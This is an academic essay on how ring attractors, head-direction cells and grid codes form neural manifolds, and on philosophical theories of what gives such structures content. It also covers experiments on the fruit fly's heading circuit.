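# Ring Attractors, Head-Direction Cells and Grid Codes as Precedents for Reading Content off Neural Manifolds

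## How population activity forms a ring or a torus

Head-direction cells are neurons that fire at a high rate when an animal's head points in one particular direction, and slowly or not at all otherwise. James Ranck reported them in the rat in 1984. *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* (Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues, 1994) explains that the finding was surprising because a cell preferred the same compass direction wherever the rat stood, which is hard to explain as a simple response to something the rat sees. Grid cells, which researchers found later in another part of the brain, fire at regularly spaced places in the animal's surroundings. When researchers record many cells of either type together and plot their joint activity, the points form a ring for head-direction cells and a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, for grid cells. Neuroscientists usually say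 that positions on these shapes represent directions and places. Philosophers disagree about what justifies that interpretation, and the same question now arises for the circles and helices that researchers have found in language models.

### From firing rates to a shape

The population activity of a group of neurons is the list of their firing rates at a given moment, one number per neuron. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* (De and Chaudhuri, 2023) describes a recording as a cloud of such points, one for each moment, and any structure in the activity appears as a shape in the cloud.

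Neuroscientists call such a shape a manifold when it has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Its dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which is one for a ring and two for a torus, even if the recording covers a thousand neurons. Mathematicians use "manifold" more strictly, and Westheimer (2026), in *Neural and perceptual manifolds regarded geometrically*, concedes that some neural manifolds would not meet the most rigorous definitions. A more important difference is that "manifold" here means the shape on which the observed points lie, whereas Perich and Narain (2025), in *A neural manifold view of the brain*, use it for all the collective states that a population could take, given its wiring and the animal's behaviour. An observed ring might get its shape from the wiring or from the behaviour.

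A tuning curve is a neuron's average firing rate as a function of some measured variable, such as the direction of the head. For the rat's head-direction cells it is a single hump, on the order of 90 degrees wide. A broader and mathematically simpler curve comes from work on the motor cortex of monkeys. Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues had a monkey move its arm from a central point in eight directions, and about three quarters of the movement-related cells fired most for one preferred direction and gradually less for directions further from it, as *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* recounts. A cosine describes this well. In the notation of *Functional architecture of M1 cells encoding movement direction*, slightly simplified, the rate is

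f(θ) = b + k cos(θ − p)

where θ is the direction, p the neuron's preferred direction, b its average rate and k the amount by which the rate rises above average at the peak.

Now suppose that eight neurons have this kind of tuning to the direction of the head, with preferred directions 45° apart, and let b and k both be 10 spikes per second. Their rates when the head points to 0° and to 45° are:

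| Preferred direction | Rate at 0° | Rate at 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20.0 | 17.1 |
| 45° | 17.1 | 20.0 |
| 90° | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| 135° | 2.9 | 10.0 |
| 180° | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| 225° | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 270° | 10.0 | 2.9 |
| 315° | 17.1 | 10.0 |

Each column is one point in an eight-dimensional space. As the head turns slowly away from 0°, all the rates change gradually, so the point moves without jumping. At 360° every rate is back at its starting value, which closes the path. Because no two directions give the same eight rates, the path is a loop that never crosses itself.

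With cosine tuning, the loop is a perfect circle. Because cos(θ − p) equals cos θ cos p + sin θ sin p, every list of rates is a fixed baseline plus cos θ times one fixed pattern plus sin θ times another. The two patterns are at right angles and equally long, so the points lie on a flat circle, here with a radius of 20 spikes per second. Other tuning curves bend the circle. De and Chaudhuri show that as tuning narrows, the ring winds through more dimensions of the surrounding space, in inverse proportion to the width of the curves, but remains a one-dimensional loop. Some head-direction cells in mice have tuning curves with several peaks. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) point out in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition* that this changes how the ring sits in the space, but it is still a ring.

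The direction θ can be recovered from the firing rates by giving each neuron an arrow that points in its preferred direction, with a length equal to its rate, and adding the arrows. The baselines cancel, and the sum points to θ. This method requires the neurons' preferred directions, which the experimenter found by comparing their activity with the animal's head direction. Adding 30° to every preferred direction would raise the decoded angle by 30° for the same rates, and nothing in the loop itself determines which set of directions is correct.

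A torus requires a second angle. Suppose eight more neurons have cosine tuning to an angle that varies independently of θ. Each value of θ now has a full circle of points, one for each value of the second angle, and these circles together form a torus. Two angles also describe the joint activity of grid cells, although the cells do not divide neatly into two groups.

### How a network can hold a value

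The usual explanation of the head-direction ring is that the neurons act on one another so that the ring states, and only those, are self-sustaining. The table alone doesn't show that the eight neurons are connected, because eight separate wires from a compass could produce the same table.

*Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2022) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A marble in a bowl has one resting point, while a marble in a circular groove can rest anywhere along the groove and rolls back down if pushed up the side. Like the circular groove, a continuous attractor has many resting states. It is a recurrent network (one whose neurons feed back on one another) with a continuous family of self-sustaining states, to which activity returns after a small disturbance. If those states form a closed loop, the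 network is a ring attractor.

A model of a ring attractor arranges neurons in a circle by preferred direction. Neurons with similar preferences excite each other, those with very different preferences inhibit each other, and all receive the same steady input. If a few neighbours happen to be slightly more active than the rest, they excite each other further and suppress the others until one localised peak of activity remains, called the bump. Because the wiring is the same from every position on the circle, a bump that can survive in one place can survive in any other. The circle describes how the neurons are connected, and Khona and Fiete note that scrambling their locations while keeping their connections doesn't change the mathematics.

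Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, give an equation simple enough to work by hand. Without turning signals it reads

τ dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ Wⱼₖ φ(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the total input to neuron j, and τ sets how fast it changes. The term −hⱼ makes activity die away if nothing keeps it up. The sum adds the influence of all N neurons, with Wⱼₖ the strength of the connection from neuron k to neuron j, and c is the steady input. The function φ turns input into a firing rate: it leaves positive values as they are and turns negative values into zero. The connections follow a cosine,

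Wⱼₖ = −I + E cos(θⱼ − θₖ)

where θⱼ and θₖ are the preferred directions and I and E are positive numbers for the strength of the uniform inhibition and of the part that depends on direction.

In a ring of six neurons 60° apart, with E = 4, I = 1 and c = 4, each neuron acts on itself with strength +3, on its neighbours with +1, on those two steps away with −3 and on the one opposite with −5. Suppose the neuron at 0° fires at 12, its two neighbours at 6 and the rest not at all. The neighbour at 60° then receives 12 × 1 from the neuron at 0°, 6 × 3 from itself and 6 × (−3) from the neuron at −60°, a total of 12. Dividing by six gives 2, and the steady input of 4 raises this to 6, the rate the neuron already had. The same calculation gives −6 for the neuron at 120°, so it stays silent. The bump therefore persists without any outside signal about direction.

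The bump can also sit elsewhere. If 2 units move from the neuron at −60° to the one at 60°, the neurons at 0°, 60° and −60° fire at 12, 8 and 4, and these rates also reproduce themselves. So do rates of 12, 12 and 0, which put the bump halfway between two neurons, and all the rates in between. Adding 2 units to both neighbours instead creates a surplus that dies away. *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation* (Chen, Hua and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that a push along the manifold shifts the bump and nothing restores it, whereas the network suppresses the distortion caused by a push off the manifold.

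The example works only because of the choice of E. For six neurons, three of them active, the feedback restores a fraction E/4 of any difference between the two flanks of the bump. At E = 4 this exactly offsets the decay. At E = 3 it restores only three quarters, so the difference fades and the bump slides until it is centred on the nearest neuron. The network can then hold only six directions. Noorman and colleagues proved that a network of N neurons of this type has only N − 3 settings of E at which the bump can rest at any angle. Theorists had generally assumed that a continuous range of directions requires a very large network, in which the gaps between resting places become negligible. Random disturbances along the ring go uncorrected and add up, and according to Khona and Fiete the resulting variance grows with time but shrinks with the number of neurons.

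### Moving the bump, and path integration

The bump must also move when the animal turns. To move it, Noorman and colleagues add a second set of connections, v sin(θⱼ − θₖ), where v is a signal proportional to turning speed. The cosine connections are symmetric, so two neurons affect each other equally, whereas the sine connections make each neuron excite those on one side of it and inhibit those on the other. In the six-neuron example, with the bump centred on 0°, the sine connections add about 2.6 × v to the input of the neuron at 60°, subtract the same amount from the input of the neuron at −60°, and leave the input of the neuron at 0° unchanged. The network does not undo this kind of change, so the bump moves towards 60°. When v returns to zero, the bump stays at its new position.

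Kulkarni, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure–function relationships*, arrived at the same mechanism by calculating which change of activity in a ring attractor of 25 neurons would need the least input energy. A sideways shift of the bump needed far less than any other change. For a larger rotation, the input that used the least energy raised the drive ahead of the bump and lowered it behind.

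Real neurons cannot easily rescale their connections from moment to moment, so models usually use extra cells to move the bump. Khona and Fiete call one such design a copy-and-offset construction. One copy of the ring has connections skewed clockwise, and another has connections skewed anticlockwise. At rest, the two copies drive the bump equally in opposite directions, so it stays still. A turn makes one copy more active, and the bump moves in the direction of that copy's skew. The fly's brain contains cells wired much like this.

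The result is path integration, which means updating an estimate of direction or position by adding up one's own movements. For direction,

θ(t) = θ(0) + ∫ ω dt

where θ(0) is the starting direction and ω the speed of turning. An animal that turns 90° left in the dark and then 30° right can work out that it now faces 60° left of where it began. For position, each small step has to be added with both its length and its direction. The bump does this sum because each push starts from wherever the last one left it. A single neuron typically sums its inputs over only 10 to 100 milliseconds, Khona and Fiete report, whereas a continuous attractor can extend this to somewhere between one and a hundred seconds. There are two weaknesses. The sum contains no information about θ(0), which has to come from elsewhere, and an error in any step stays in the total.

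### Varying with direction, lying on a ring, representing direction

The phrase "head-direction ring" combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that activity varies with direction, which tuning curves establish using a record of where the head was pointing. The second is that activity lies on a ring, which can be checked from the cloud of points without any record of the head. The third is that the activity represents direction.

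Direction tuning and a ring in the joint activity can each occur without the other. If all eight neurons in the table preferred 0°, their activity would still vary with direction, but the points would lie along a line segment, and 45° to the left would give the same rates as 45° to the right. Langdon and colleagues cite recordings of the opposite case, in which the head-direction ring persists in sleeping mice even though the animals aren't changing direction, so there is no tuning curve to plot. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells*, Grieves, Shinder and colleagues (2022) rotated rats under conditions that disoriented them, and found that the cells kept firing but no longer for particular directions. The cells therefore no longer showed evidence of tuning, but determining whether their joint activity still fell on a ring would require a separate measurement.

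Even when both hold, representation does not follow automatically. A weathercock's shadow varies with the wind, and its positions on a sunny day might well trace a loop, but few people would say the shadow is right or wrong about anything. Neuroscientists differ in how they use the term. Khona and Fiete call it representation when inputs are assigned to internal states that can be reproducibly retrieved, which leaves open what would make a state mistaken. De and Chaudhuri make a stronger claim when they describe the variable behind a ring attractor as the network's estimate of heading, because an estimate can be wrong.

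Philosophers have terms for the stronger claim, and a compass can illustrate them. The needle is the vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing. Its content is what it represents, for instance that north is in the direction it points, and this content determines what the world must be like for the needle to be accurate. A magnet placed beside the compass pulls the needle towards it. If the needle still represents north as the direction it points, it is now wrong. This is misrepresentation, in which the vehicle keeps its content but the world does not match it.

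Alternatively, perhaps the compass needle only ever indicated the direction of the magnetic field where it sits. If so, it is accurate even beside the magnet, and the hiker made the mistake by taking that direction for north. Both descriptions fit how the needle moves. When the facts about a vehicle fit several incompatible contents equally well, its content is indeterminate.

The content of a bump can be ambiguous in the same way. After a rat has walked about in the dark, the direction read from its ring may differ from the direction of its head by 20°. If the bump represents which way the head points in the room, it is wrong by 20°. If it represents the running total of the turning signals that have reached the network, it may be exactly right. The firing rates and the ring are the same on either reading, so choosing between the readings requires a theory of content, an account of what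 gives a vehicle its content.

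## Philosophical grounds for assigning content to a neural structure

A theory of content has to allow for error. If a rat's head-direction ring is 20° off after a walk in the dark, the theory should let us determine whether the ring misrepresents the rat's heading in the room or correctly represents something else. Philosophers have tried to settle such cases by appeal to statistical correlation, biological function or structural similarity, usually in combination. A few think that scientists assign the content for their own purposes and that no further fact makes the assignment correct.

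### Covariation

On the simplest view, a neural state represents whatever it carries information about. A state carries information about a condition if its occurrence changes the probability that the condition holds, as smoke makes fire more likely. Head-direction cells easily meet this standard, since their tuning curves show that their firing rates vary with head direction. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, note that most experiments in systems neuroscience look for relations of this kind.

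They also explain why correlation is not enough to determine content. Many animals flee when a dark shape expands in their field of view. The activity that triggers the escape may correlate best with the expanding shape, but a pattern of light is harmless, and fleeing makes sense because a predator may be approaching. The activity can correlate weakly with predators even when the system works well, because fleeing needlessly harms an animal much less than failing to flee from a hawk.

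The rat's ring raises the same problem, because in the dark its activity tracks the running total of turning signals more closely than the head's actual direction. If the ring represented whatever its activity tracked most closely, the 20° discrepancy would not be an error, and most other errors could be explained away the same way.

The philosopher William Ramsey doubts that a state which merely responds to something represents anything. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, gives the example of cells in the frog's visual system that fire at passing bugs and trigger a snap of the tongue. These cells are only a link in a causal chain from bug to tongue, whereas a fuel gauge covaries with the fuel and is also used by a driver as a source of information. Ramsey therefore challenges anyone who posits a representation to describe the job it does as a representation.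 Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, describe a recent exchange in which John Krakauer and Ramsey want evidence of how later computations use the state, while Kenneth Aizawa thinks that neuroscientists can infer representations from behaviour without relying on covariation.

Defenders of covariation usually answer by adding conditions. Baker and colleagues require that the activity correlate with what it represents, that it affect behaviour, that the behaviour fail without it, and that it have a purpose which determines which cases are errors. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) lets a correlation fix content only if it directly explains how the system succeeds at its tasks. If the task is to get back to a feeding place, this would favour the direction of the head in the room over the running total, because the running total helps the rat only because it usually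 matches that direction.

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist whom Baker and colleagues cite, objects that a code seen by the experimenter need not be a code for the animal. The experimenter records both the neurons and the stimulus and can look up which activity goes with which stimulus, whereas the animal has only the activity. Decoding a direction by adding arrows, for instance, requires the experimenter's list of preferred directions. One can reply that the rat needs no list, as long as the cells downstream are connected so that each state of the ring leads to a suitable turn. But a tuning curve is no evidence of such connections, so anyone who gives this reply must also study the consumer, the downstream process that uses the vehicle to produce behaviour or further computation.

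### Selected function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts because they pump. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping fails to perform it. Teleological theories of content, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander did much to develop, use this kind of failure to explain misrepresentation. If selection favoured the ring because it kept track of where the head points in the room, then a ring whose activity is 20° off misrepresents the head's direction, even if it has added up its inputs correctly.

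The difficulty is that selection acts on properties that occur together. If an animal flees from expanding dark shapes, its ancestors that fled from such shapes were also the ones that fled from predators. Given the same evolutionary history, Millikan asks what had to be true for the consumer's response to be useful, which suggests that the state represents a predator. Neander asks what the mechanism that produces the state was selected to respond to, which suggests that the state represents an expanding dark shape.

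Shea accepts some indeterminacy of this sort. According to Burnston's *Contents, vehicles, and complex data analysis in neuroscience* (2020), Shea considers it harmless where either content would explain the behaviour equally well. That may be fair for the fleeing animal, but it is harder to accept for the rat, where the choice of content determines whether the ring misrepresents anything.

Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, raises a different worry, directed at Fred Dretske's theory that a period of learning fixes what a state is supposed to indicate. The worry is that brains never stop learning. Adults adapt to goggles that invert the visual field, for example, long after any early training period should have ended. Shea's version handles this better. Shea defines a task function as an outcome that a system reaches robustly, from various starting points, and that some feedback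 process has stabilised. That process may be natural selection, a contribution to the organism's survival, or learning, including quite recent learning, so an adult who adapts to the goggles can acquire new task functions.

### Why similarity of structure is cheap

A map represents a region partly because distances between its marks mirror distances between towns. The head-direction ring invites the same treatment, since neighbouring states go with neighbouring directions and opposite states with opposite directions. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. In Shea's definition, it requires a function f that assigns each vehicle to a thing in the world, a relation V among the vehicles and a relation H among the things, such that for every pair

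V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

In words, two vehicles stand in relation V exactly when the things assigned to them stand in relation H.

Almost anything satisfies this definition. For example, a pen, a mug, a key and a coin can be paired, in that order, with north, east, south and west. Each direction is a quarter turn clockwise from the one before it, and north is a quarter turn clockwise from west. We can define a relation that holds between the mug and the pen, the key and the mug, the coin and the key, and the pen and the coin, and between no other pair. Under this relation, the four objects have the same structure as the four directions. The other 23 ways of pairing them also work if the relation is redefined to match.

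In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. Newman argued that any collection with enough members can have any structure, so knowing the structure alone tells us little more than how many things there are. The same objection applies to brains, where a structural correspondence between neural states and directions is not a discovery until someone restricts which relations count.

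Shea wants a reason for excluding any relation, and considers it too strict to admit only natural relations, such as distance or weight, and exclude all invented ones. Shea's criterion is whether the system uses the correspondence. A correspondence is exploitable by a system if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to relation V, and if relation H and the things it relates matter to the system's tasks. It fixes content if the system actually exploits it, which means that the correspondence directly explains, through the steps of the processing, how the system performs those tasks. The relation among the pen, mug, key and coin does not qualify, because nothing responds to it.

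Shea's main example is the place cells of the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for nearby spots tend to activate one another, even though the cells are not laid out in the tissue like a map. When the rat is at rest, the cells also fire in sequences that match routes, including routes to food that the rat is about to take. Shea supposes that the rat compares these sequences and takes the route with the shortest one. If so, activation of one cell by another stands in for nearness, and the rat finds short routes because the two correspond. If the sequences had no effect on the rat's choices, the correspondence would still exist but would not fix any content.

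Different honeybee dances indicate different directions to nectar, and the relations among the dances mirror the relations among the directions. But a bee that follows one dance does not compare it with others. Shea therefore concludes that each dance gets its content from correlation and that the system of dances is not a structural representation. The same would be true of a head-direction ring if its consumers used only the current state. For the circular arrangement to contribute to the content, some process would have to use a relation between states, such as the angle between the current direction and the direction of a goal.

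Even where a process exploits the structure, the structure may fix only part of the content. For place cells, Shea says that correlation fixes which spot each cell stands for, while the structural correspondence makes the activation of one cell by another represent nearness. Similarly, the structure of a ring could fix the angles between the directions its states stand for, but correlation would have to fix which direction each state stands for, because rotating the whole ring leaves those angles unchanged.

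### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Paweł Gładziejewski starts from Ramsey's challenge and answers it with a job description modelled on maps. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, proposes four conditions, which Facchin states as follows for a vehicle V, a target T and a system S that contains V:

1. *Structural similarity.* V is structurally similar to T.
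2. *Action guidance.* That similarity allows V to guide S's actions with regard to T.
3. *Decouplability.* V can guide action in this way even when it is decoupled from T.
4. *Error detection.* S can detect V's representational errors.

Facchin says that a vehicle V is structurally similar to a target T only if some parts of V map one-to-one onto some parts of T. There must also be one relation among the parts of V and one among the parts of T, such that whenever the first holds between two parts of V, the second holds between the corresponding parts of T. The same two relations must be used for all the mapped parts, so a map that showed some distances by spacing and others by colour would fail.

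Action guidance means that the system's chances of success depend on how good the similarity is, just as a traveller with a worse map gets lost more often. Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, describes a test for this. If a better match between the two relations makes success more likely, we have some evidence that the system uses the correspondence.

Facchin applies similar reasoning to the body map in the cortex, where neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Hartmann and colleagues fitted rats with a cap of infrared sensors wired to this region. In some rats the wiring followed the body map, so that the front sensor fed the area for the head, and in others it did not. All the rats learned to discriminate infrared lights about equally well, though those with the scrambled wiring took longer. Facchin infers that the spatial layout does not guide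 action. The slower learning still needs explaining, and Facchin admits the further complication that the scrambling also changed which inputs the neurons received.

V is decoupled from T when T is not causally affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map of Tokyo to plan a trip. This requirement is hard to meet for any state that represents the animal's own present condition. Facchin rejects the idea that the state of the whole brain is a structural representation of the animal's overall state, because nothing could decouple the two. A ring that only ever followed the current direction of the head would face the same difficulty.

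According to Facchin, a sufficiently complex system that uses a map to guide its actions needs nothing more to detect errors, because repeated failure is a sign that the map is wrong.

Facchin states the four conditions with "if and only if", so a vehicle that fails any one of them is not a structural representation. In Gładziejewski's original proposal, the conditions are jointly sufficient, because anything that meets all four is close enough to a map, but they are not individually necessary. A neural structure that meets only three may therefore still represent, though meeting three is not enough to show that it does.

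### Whether using a structure marks a distinctive kind

Many philosophers hope that structural representations are clearly different in kind from detectors, such as the frog's bug cells, and that they are clear cases of representation because they exploit a structural correspondence. Artiga thinks "exploit" can mean at least five different things, each more demanding than the last.

| What the mechanism must do | Artiga's example |
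|---|---|
| Use single states that match the world thanks to a correspondence | A cricket's cell that is on when there is bat ultrasound and off when there is none |
| Use the relation between states as well | A bee's learned association between yellow and nectar |
| Contain a component that responds to that relation | Cells that detect when two others fire in time, a proposed sign that roundness and yellowness belong to one object |
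| Perform varied mathematical operations on the states | An animal's comparison of a remembered view with the present one in order to find food |
| Work offline, without current input from the target | A rat's place cells during planning |

Under the loosest definition, even the cricket's cell qualifies, and the distinction from detectors disappears. The strictest definition admits only impressive cases, but Artiga suspects that these seem representational because of the added features rather than the structural correspondence. Planning a route to an absent goal looks representational because the goal is absent, whereas the cricket's cell also relies on a structural correspondence but is not a clear case of representation. The features also do not always occur together. A circadian clock, for example, is a kind of detector but keeps time for days without input. Artiga therefore doubts that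 the strict definition picks out a natural kind.

A structuralist can reply that planning would be impossible without the correspondence. Artiga accepts that the correspondence helps to explain why the behaviour succeeds, and denies only that this is what makes the mechanism a representation. Artiga also sets aside the question of what determines content, so someone could agree that structural representation is an untidy category and still hold, as Shea does, that an exploited correspondence helps to determine what a given state is about.

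### Whether a space of activity can be a vehicle

The most direct threat to reading content off a ring or torus is Facchin's argument that such a shape cannot be a vehicle. The argument concerns activation spaces, where an activation space is the set of all the responses that a group of neurons can produce. It can be laid out in steps:

1. A structural representation requires a single vehicle that is structurally similar to its target.
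2. In an activation space, the similarity holds between many responses and many targets. If the space is to be the single vehicle, the responses must be its material parts.
3. The material parts of a thing must all be present at the same time as the thing.
4. A group of neurons can produce only one of its responses at a time.
5. So the responses are not parts of a single vehicle, and the activation space is not a structural representation.

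The brain contains one point of the head-direction ring at any moment. The loop appears only when a researcher plots the points from many moments together.

Step 3 is open to question, because a spoken sentence represents something even though its words are spoken one after another. Facchin notes that some philosophers allow a thing to have parts spread out in time, but he is sceptical of their accounts and says that the defenders of structural representation in neuroscience do not rely on them.

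Another response is to reject step 1. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of representations in which a relation among the vehicles represents a relation among the things they stand for. A collection need not exist all at once. Facchin replies, following Robert Cummins, that the parts of a map represent only because the whole map does, so a definition that begins with separate representations reverses the order of explanation. Facchin also argues that a collection is a set, sets are abstract, and a mechanism in the brain can have only concrete components.

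The second answer seems to me the weaker, because Shea does not need the set to do anything. Only the process that responds to the relation between one state and the next has to be concrete, and in the place-cell case that process would be a sequence of firing. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three ways a rat might exploit the same correspondence. It might store a list of links between pairs of places and search it, replay whole routes and compare their lengths, or let activity spread from the starting place through all the connected cells at once. Only the last works much like a single map, and Camp does not think the evidence has yet settled which one rats use.

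One could also look for the vehicle in the network instead of in its activity. A ring attractor's neurons and connections are all present at once, and the pattern of connections forms a ring. Facchin considers something similar for place cells and grants that a relation such as "tends to activate" could guide action, but objects that the mapping is not one-to-one. Place cells also respond to odours, touch and the timing of events, so each cell maps onto many things. How strongly this objection applies to a ring attractor depends on how selectively its cells respond to direction, which has to be tested by experiment.

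Facchin concedes that a single state might get its content from its place in a set of states that, taken together, mirrors a set of targets. Facchin calls such states carriers of structural content and denies only that they resemble maps. This kind of structure may be enough for someone who wants to know what a position on the ring represents.

Burnston worries about how to divide population activity into vehicles in the first place. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and had to respond to either the main direction of motion or the main colour, depending on a cue. Most of the recorded cells in the prefrontal cortex responded to some mixture of motion, colour, cue and choice, so the researchers could separate these variables only by analysing the whole population. They used principal components analysis to find the twelve directions in the space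 of activity along which responses varied most, then looked for the combinations of these directions that best tracked each variable.

Shea describes this system as having one vehicle for the cue and another, with two dimensions, for motion and colour. Burnston asks why there are not three vehicles, or one with three dimensions, and finds nothing in the data to decide it. Shea replies that lumping everything together would hide how the system does its task. Burnston answers that this makes the division useful to us without making it real. Burnston still accepts that there are vehicles, but takes them to be patterns in the activity of the whole population, distinguished by how different features of the task affect them. A ring or torus fits this description well, perhaps better than it fits the view that each vehicle is a separate piece of tissue.

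### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), treats the vehicles of representation as real but gives their content only a pragmatic role. As Mace and Roskies summarise the view in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, one mapping picks out the physical states that serve as vehicles, and another connects those states to a mathematical function that the system computes. Both mappings belong to the scientific theory. Talk of what the states are about is an "intentional gloss" that scientists add to connect the computation to the behaviour they want to explain. On this view, the theory of the ring would describe a network that adds up its input and stores the result as an angle, and "heading" would be a convenient label. The question of whether the rat's ring is really wrong by 20° would then have no answer independent of the asker's purposes.

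Mace and Roskies object that nobody can find the vehicles without the content gloss. Researchers begin with a variable such as a cue or a stimulus, look for activity that correlates with it, and revise their idea of the vehicle and its content together. They may move from single cells to a population, or from firing rates to spike timing. If content guides the search this much, Mace and Roskies see no good reason to place it outside the theory, and they suspect that Egan will have to be either a pragmatist about both vehicles and content or a realist about both.

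The head-direction ring is a better case for Egan than most, because researchers can find the ring in neural activity without tracking the head. But they knew which cells to record because Ranck had found them by their tuning to head direction. Egan could answer that how scientists found a structure does not settle what belongs in the finished theory of it. Mace and Roskies allow that a finished theory might be purely causal, but deny that it would do justice to the science that produced it.

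William Bechtel also defends representation by appealing to research practice, using the history of place cells. Once neuroscientists took these cells to represent places, they asked what exactly the cells represented, where the information came from and how the animal used it. Those questions led them to other kinds of spatial cell and to a more detailed account of the mechanism. Bechtel concludes that the researchers were committed to the representations they described, rather than adding a gloss to an already complete explanation. This history is good evidence that neuroscientists believe in these representations but weaker evidence that they are right, since a false or merely convenient assumption can also lead to discoveries, and Egan already agrees that science needs the gloss. Bechtel's case is strongest where a claim about content led to a falsifiable prediction about what the animal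 would do when the neural state was wrong.

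## The heading ring in the fly brain

In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, researchers can deliberately make the neural state misrepresent the fly's heading and observe how the fly behaves. Compass neurons, also called E-PG neurons, carry the fly's bump of activity. They receive their input in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain. Each neuron occupies one of 16 wedges of this structure, and neurons in neighbouring wedges prefer neighbouring directions. Researchers can therefore see the bump directly under a microscope, without first plotting the population activity.

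### Watching the bump

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while the fly walked on an air-supported ball. The fly's compass neurons contained a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. A curved screen showed a bright vertical stripe that moved as the fly turned the ball, as if the fly were turning in front of a fixed landmark.

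A single bump of activity about 82° wide moved around the ellipsoid body as the fly turned. The vector sum of activity across the wedges gave an angle that followed the fly's heading relative to the stripe. The offset between this angle and the heading differed from fly to fly, and according to *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (2025), it depends on modifiable synapses between visual neurons and compass neurons.

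A scene with many features produced one bump, about as wide as the bump for a single stripe, and two identical stripes also produced only one. If the bump were merely an image of what the fly saw, the scene with many features should have produced a wider and more complicated pattern. When the stripe suddenly jumped by 60° or 120°, the bump usually followed it, so a visible landmark outweighs the running total of the fly's turns.

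In complete darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, but its error tended to grow. When the fly stood still, the bump sometimes faded almost completely, but when the fly walked again, the bump reappeared at the position corresponding to the fly's last heading. Seelig and Jayaraman analysed 499 such pauses, which lasted about seven seconds on average and sometimes more than 30. The calcium signal was too slow for them to tell whether the bump represents the fly's current heading or its upcoming one.

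### Creating a second bump

These observations fit a ring attractor, but they would also fit a set of cells that each sustain their own activity. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this with optogenetics, adding a light-sensitive channel to the compass neurons and aiming a laser at one part of the ring. The flies were tethered and beating their wings. In darkness their bump persisted but seldom followed their attempts to turn, perhaps because a tethered fly lacks the usual feedback from its halteres, the small organs that sense rotation.

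After about a second of laser light, a new bump had formed at the chosen place and the old one had faded. After the laser was turned off, the new bump settled at a normal brightness and either stayed for several seconds or drifted slowly away. In another test, the researchers lit two places at once, keeping the power constant at one and raising it at the other. Once that power passed some threshold, the stronger bump always suppressed the weaker one.

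| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bump blocks the sensory input to other compass neurons but does not suppress the neurons themselves | Two bumps driven directly by laser can coexist | The stronger one suppressed the other |
| All compass neurons compete equally, with no special links between neighbours | The bump sometimes vanishes and reappears far away | It drifted gradually to nearby places |
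| Each cell sustains its own activity, or a visual signal is slowly fading | The old bump survives the arrival of a new one | The old bump disappeared |
| Compass neurons only copy a bump held elsewhere | The old bump returns when the laser goes off | The new bump remained |

In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Vivek Jayaraman called the fly's heading ring the "clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

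The exact pattern of connections is less certain. Kim and colleagues compared a model in which compass neurons excite only their near neighbours with one in which each neuron's influence follows a cosine around the whole ring. The laser power needed to make the bump jump was about the same for 90° as for 180°, which favours the first model. But they acknowledge in their supplement that, under different assumptions about the visual input, the cosine model could also reproduce how often the bump jumps when a stripe jumps.

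### How a turn moves the bump

The fly moves its bump with something close to the copy-and-offset design. Compass neurons send their output to the protocerebral bridge, a row of compartments with a left and a right half, and each half receives its own copy of the bump. A second group of cells, the shifting neurons or P-EN neurons, runs from the bridge back to the ellipsoid body and lands slightly to one side of where the signal came from. Seen from behind, the offset is clockwise for neurons from the left half of the bridge and anticlockwise for those from the right half.

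Green, Adachi and colleagues (2017), in *A neural circuit architecture for angular integration in Drosophila*, describe what should happen when the fly turns right. They divide the ellipsoid body into eight sectors, and the bump starts in sector 5:

1. Compass neurons in sector 5 excite shifting neurons at position 5 in both halves of the bridge.
2. The right turn makes the shifting neurons in the right half more active than those in the left half.
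3. The more active neurons connect to sector 4, so the compass neurons there become more active and the bump moves anticlockwise.
4. Compass neurons in sector 4 now excite position 4 in both halves of the bridge, and the cycle repeats for as long as the turn lasts.

A faster turn creates a larger imbalance and moves the bump faster. A left turn does the reverse.

Recordings support most of this. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, measured 12 shifting neurons and found that they fired on average 5.6 more spikes per second in fast turns towards their preferred side than in those away from it. The spikes came about an eighth of a second after the peak of the turn, so the cells respond to turns rather than cause them. In the ellipsoid body, the shifting neurons' bump ran ahead of the compass neurons' bump, by about 21° in the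 fastest turns. Green and colleagues also found a second type of shifting neuron whose activity rises behind the moving bump and later in the turn, perhaps to help end the movement.

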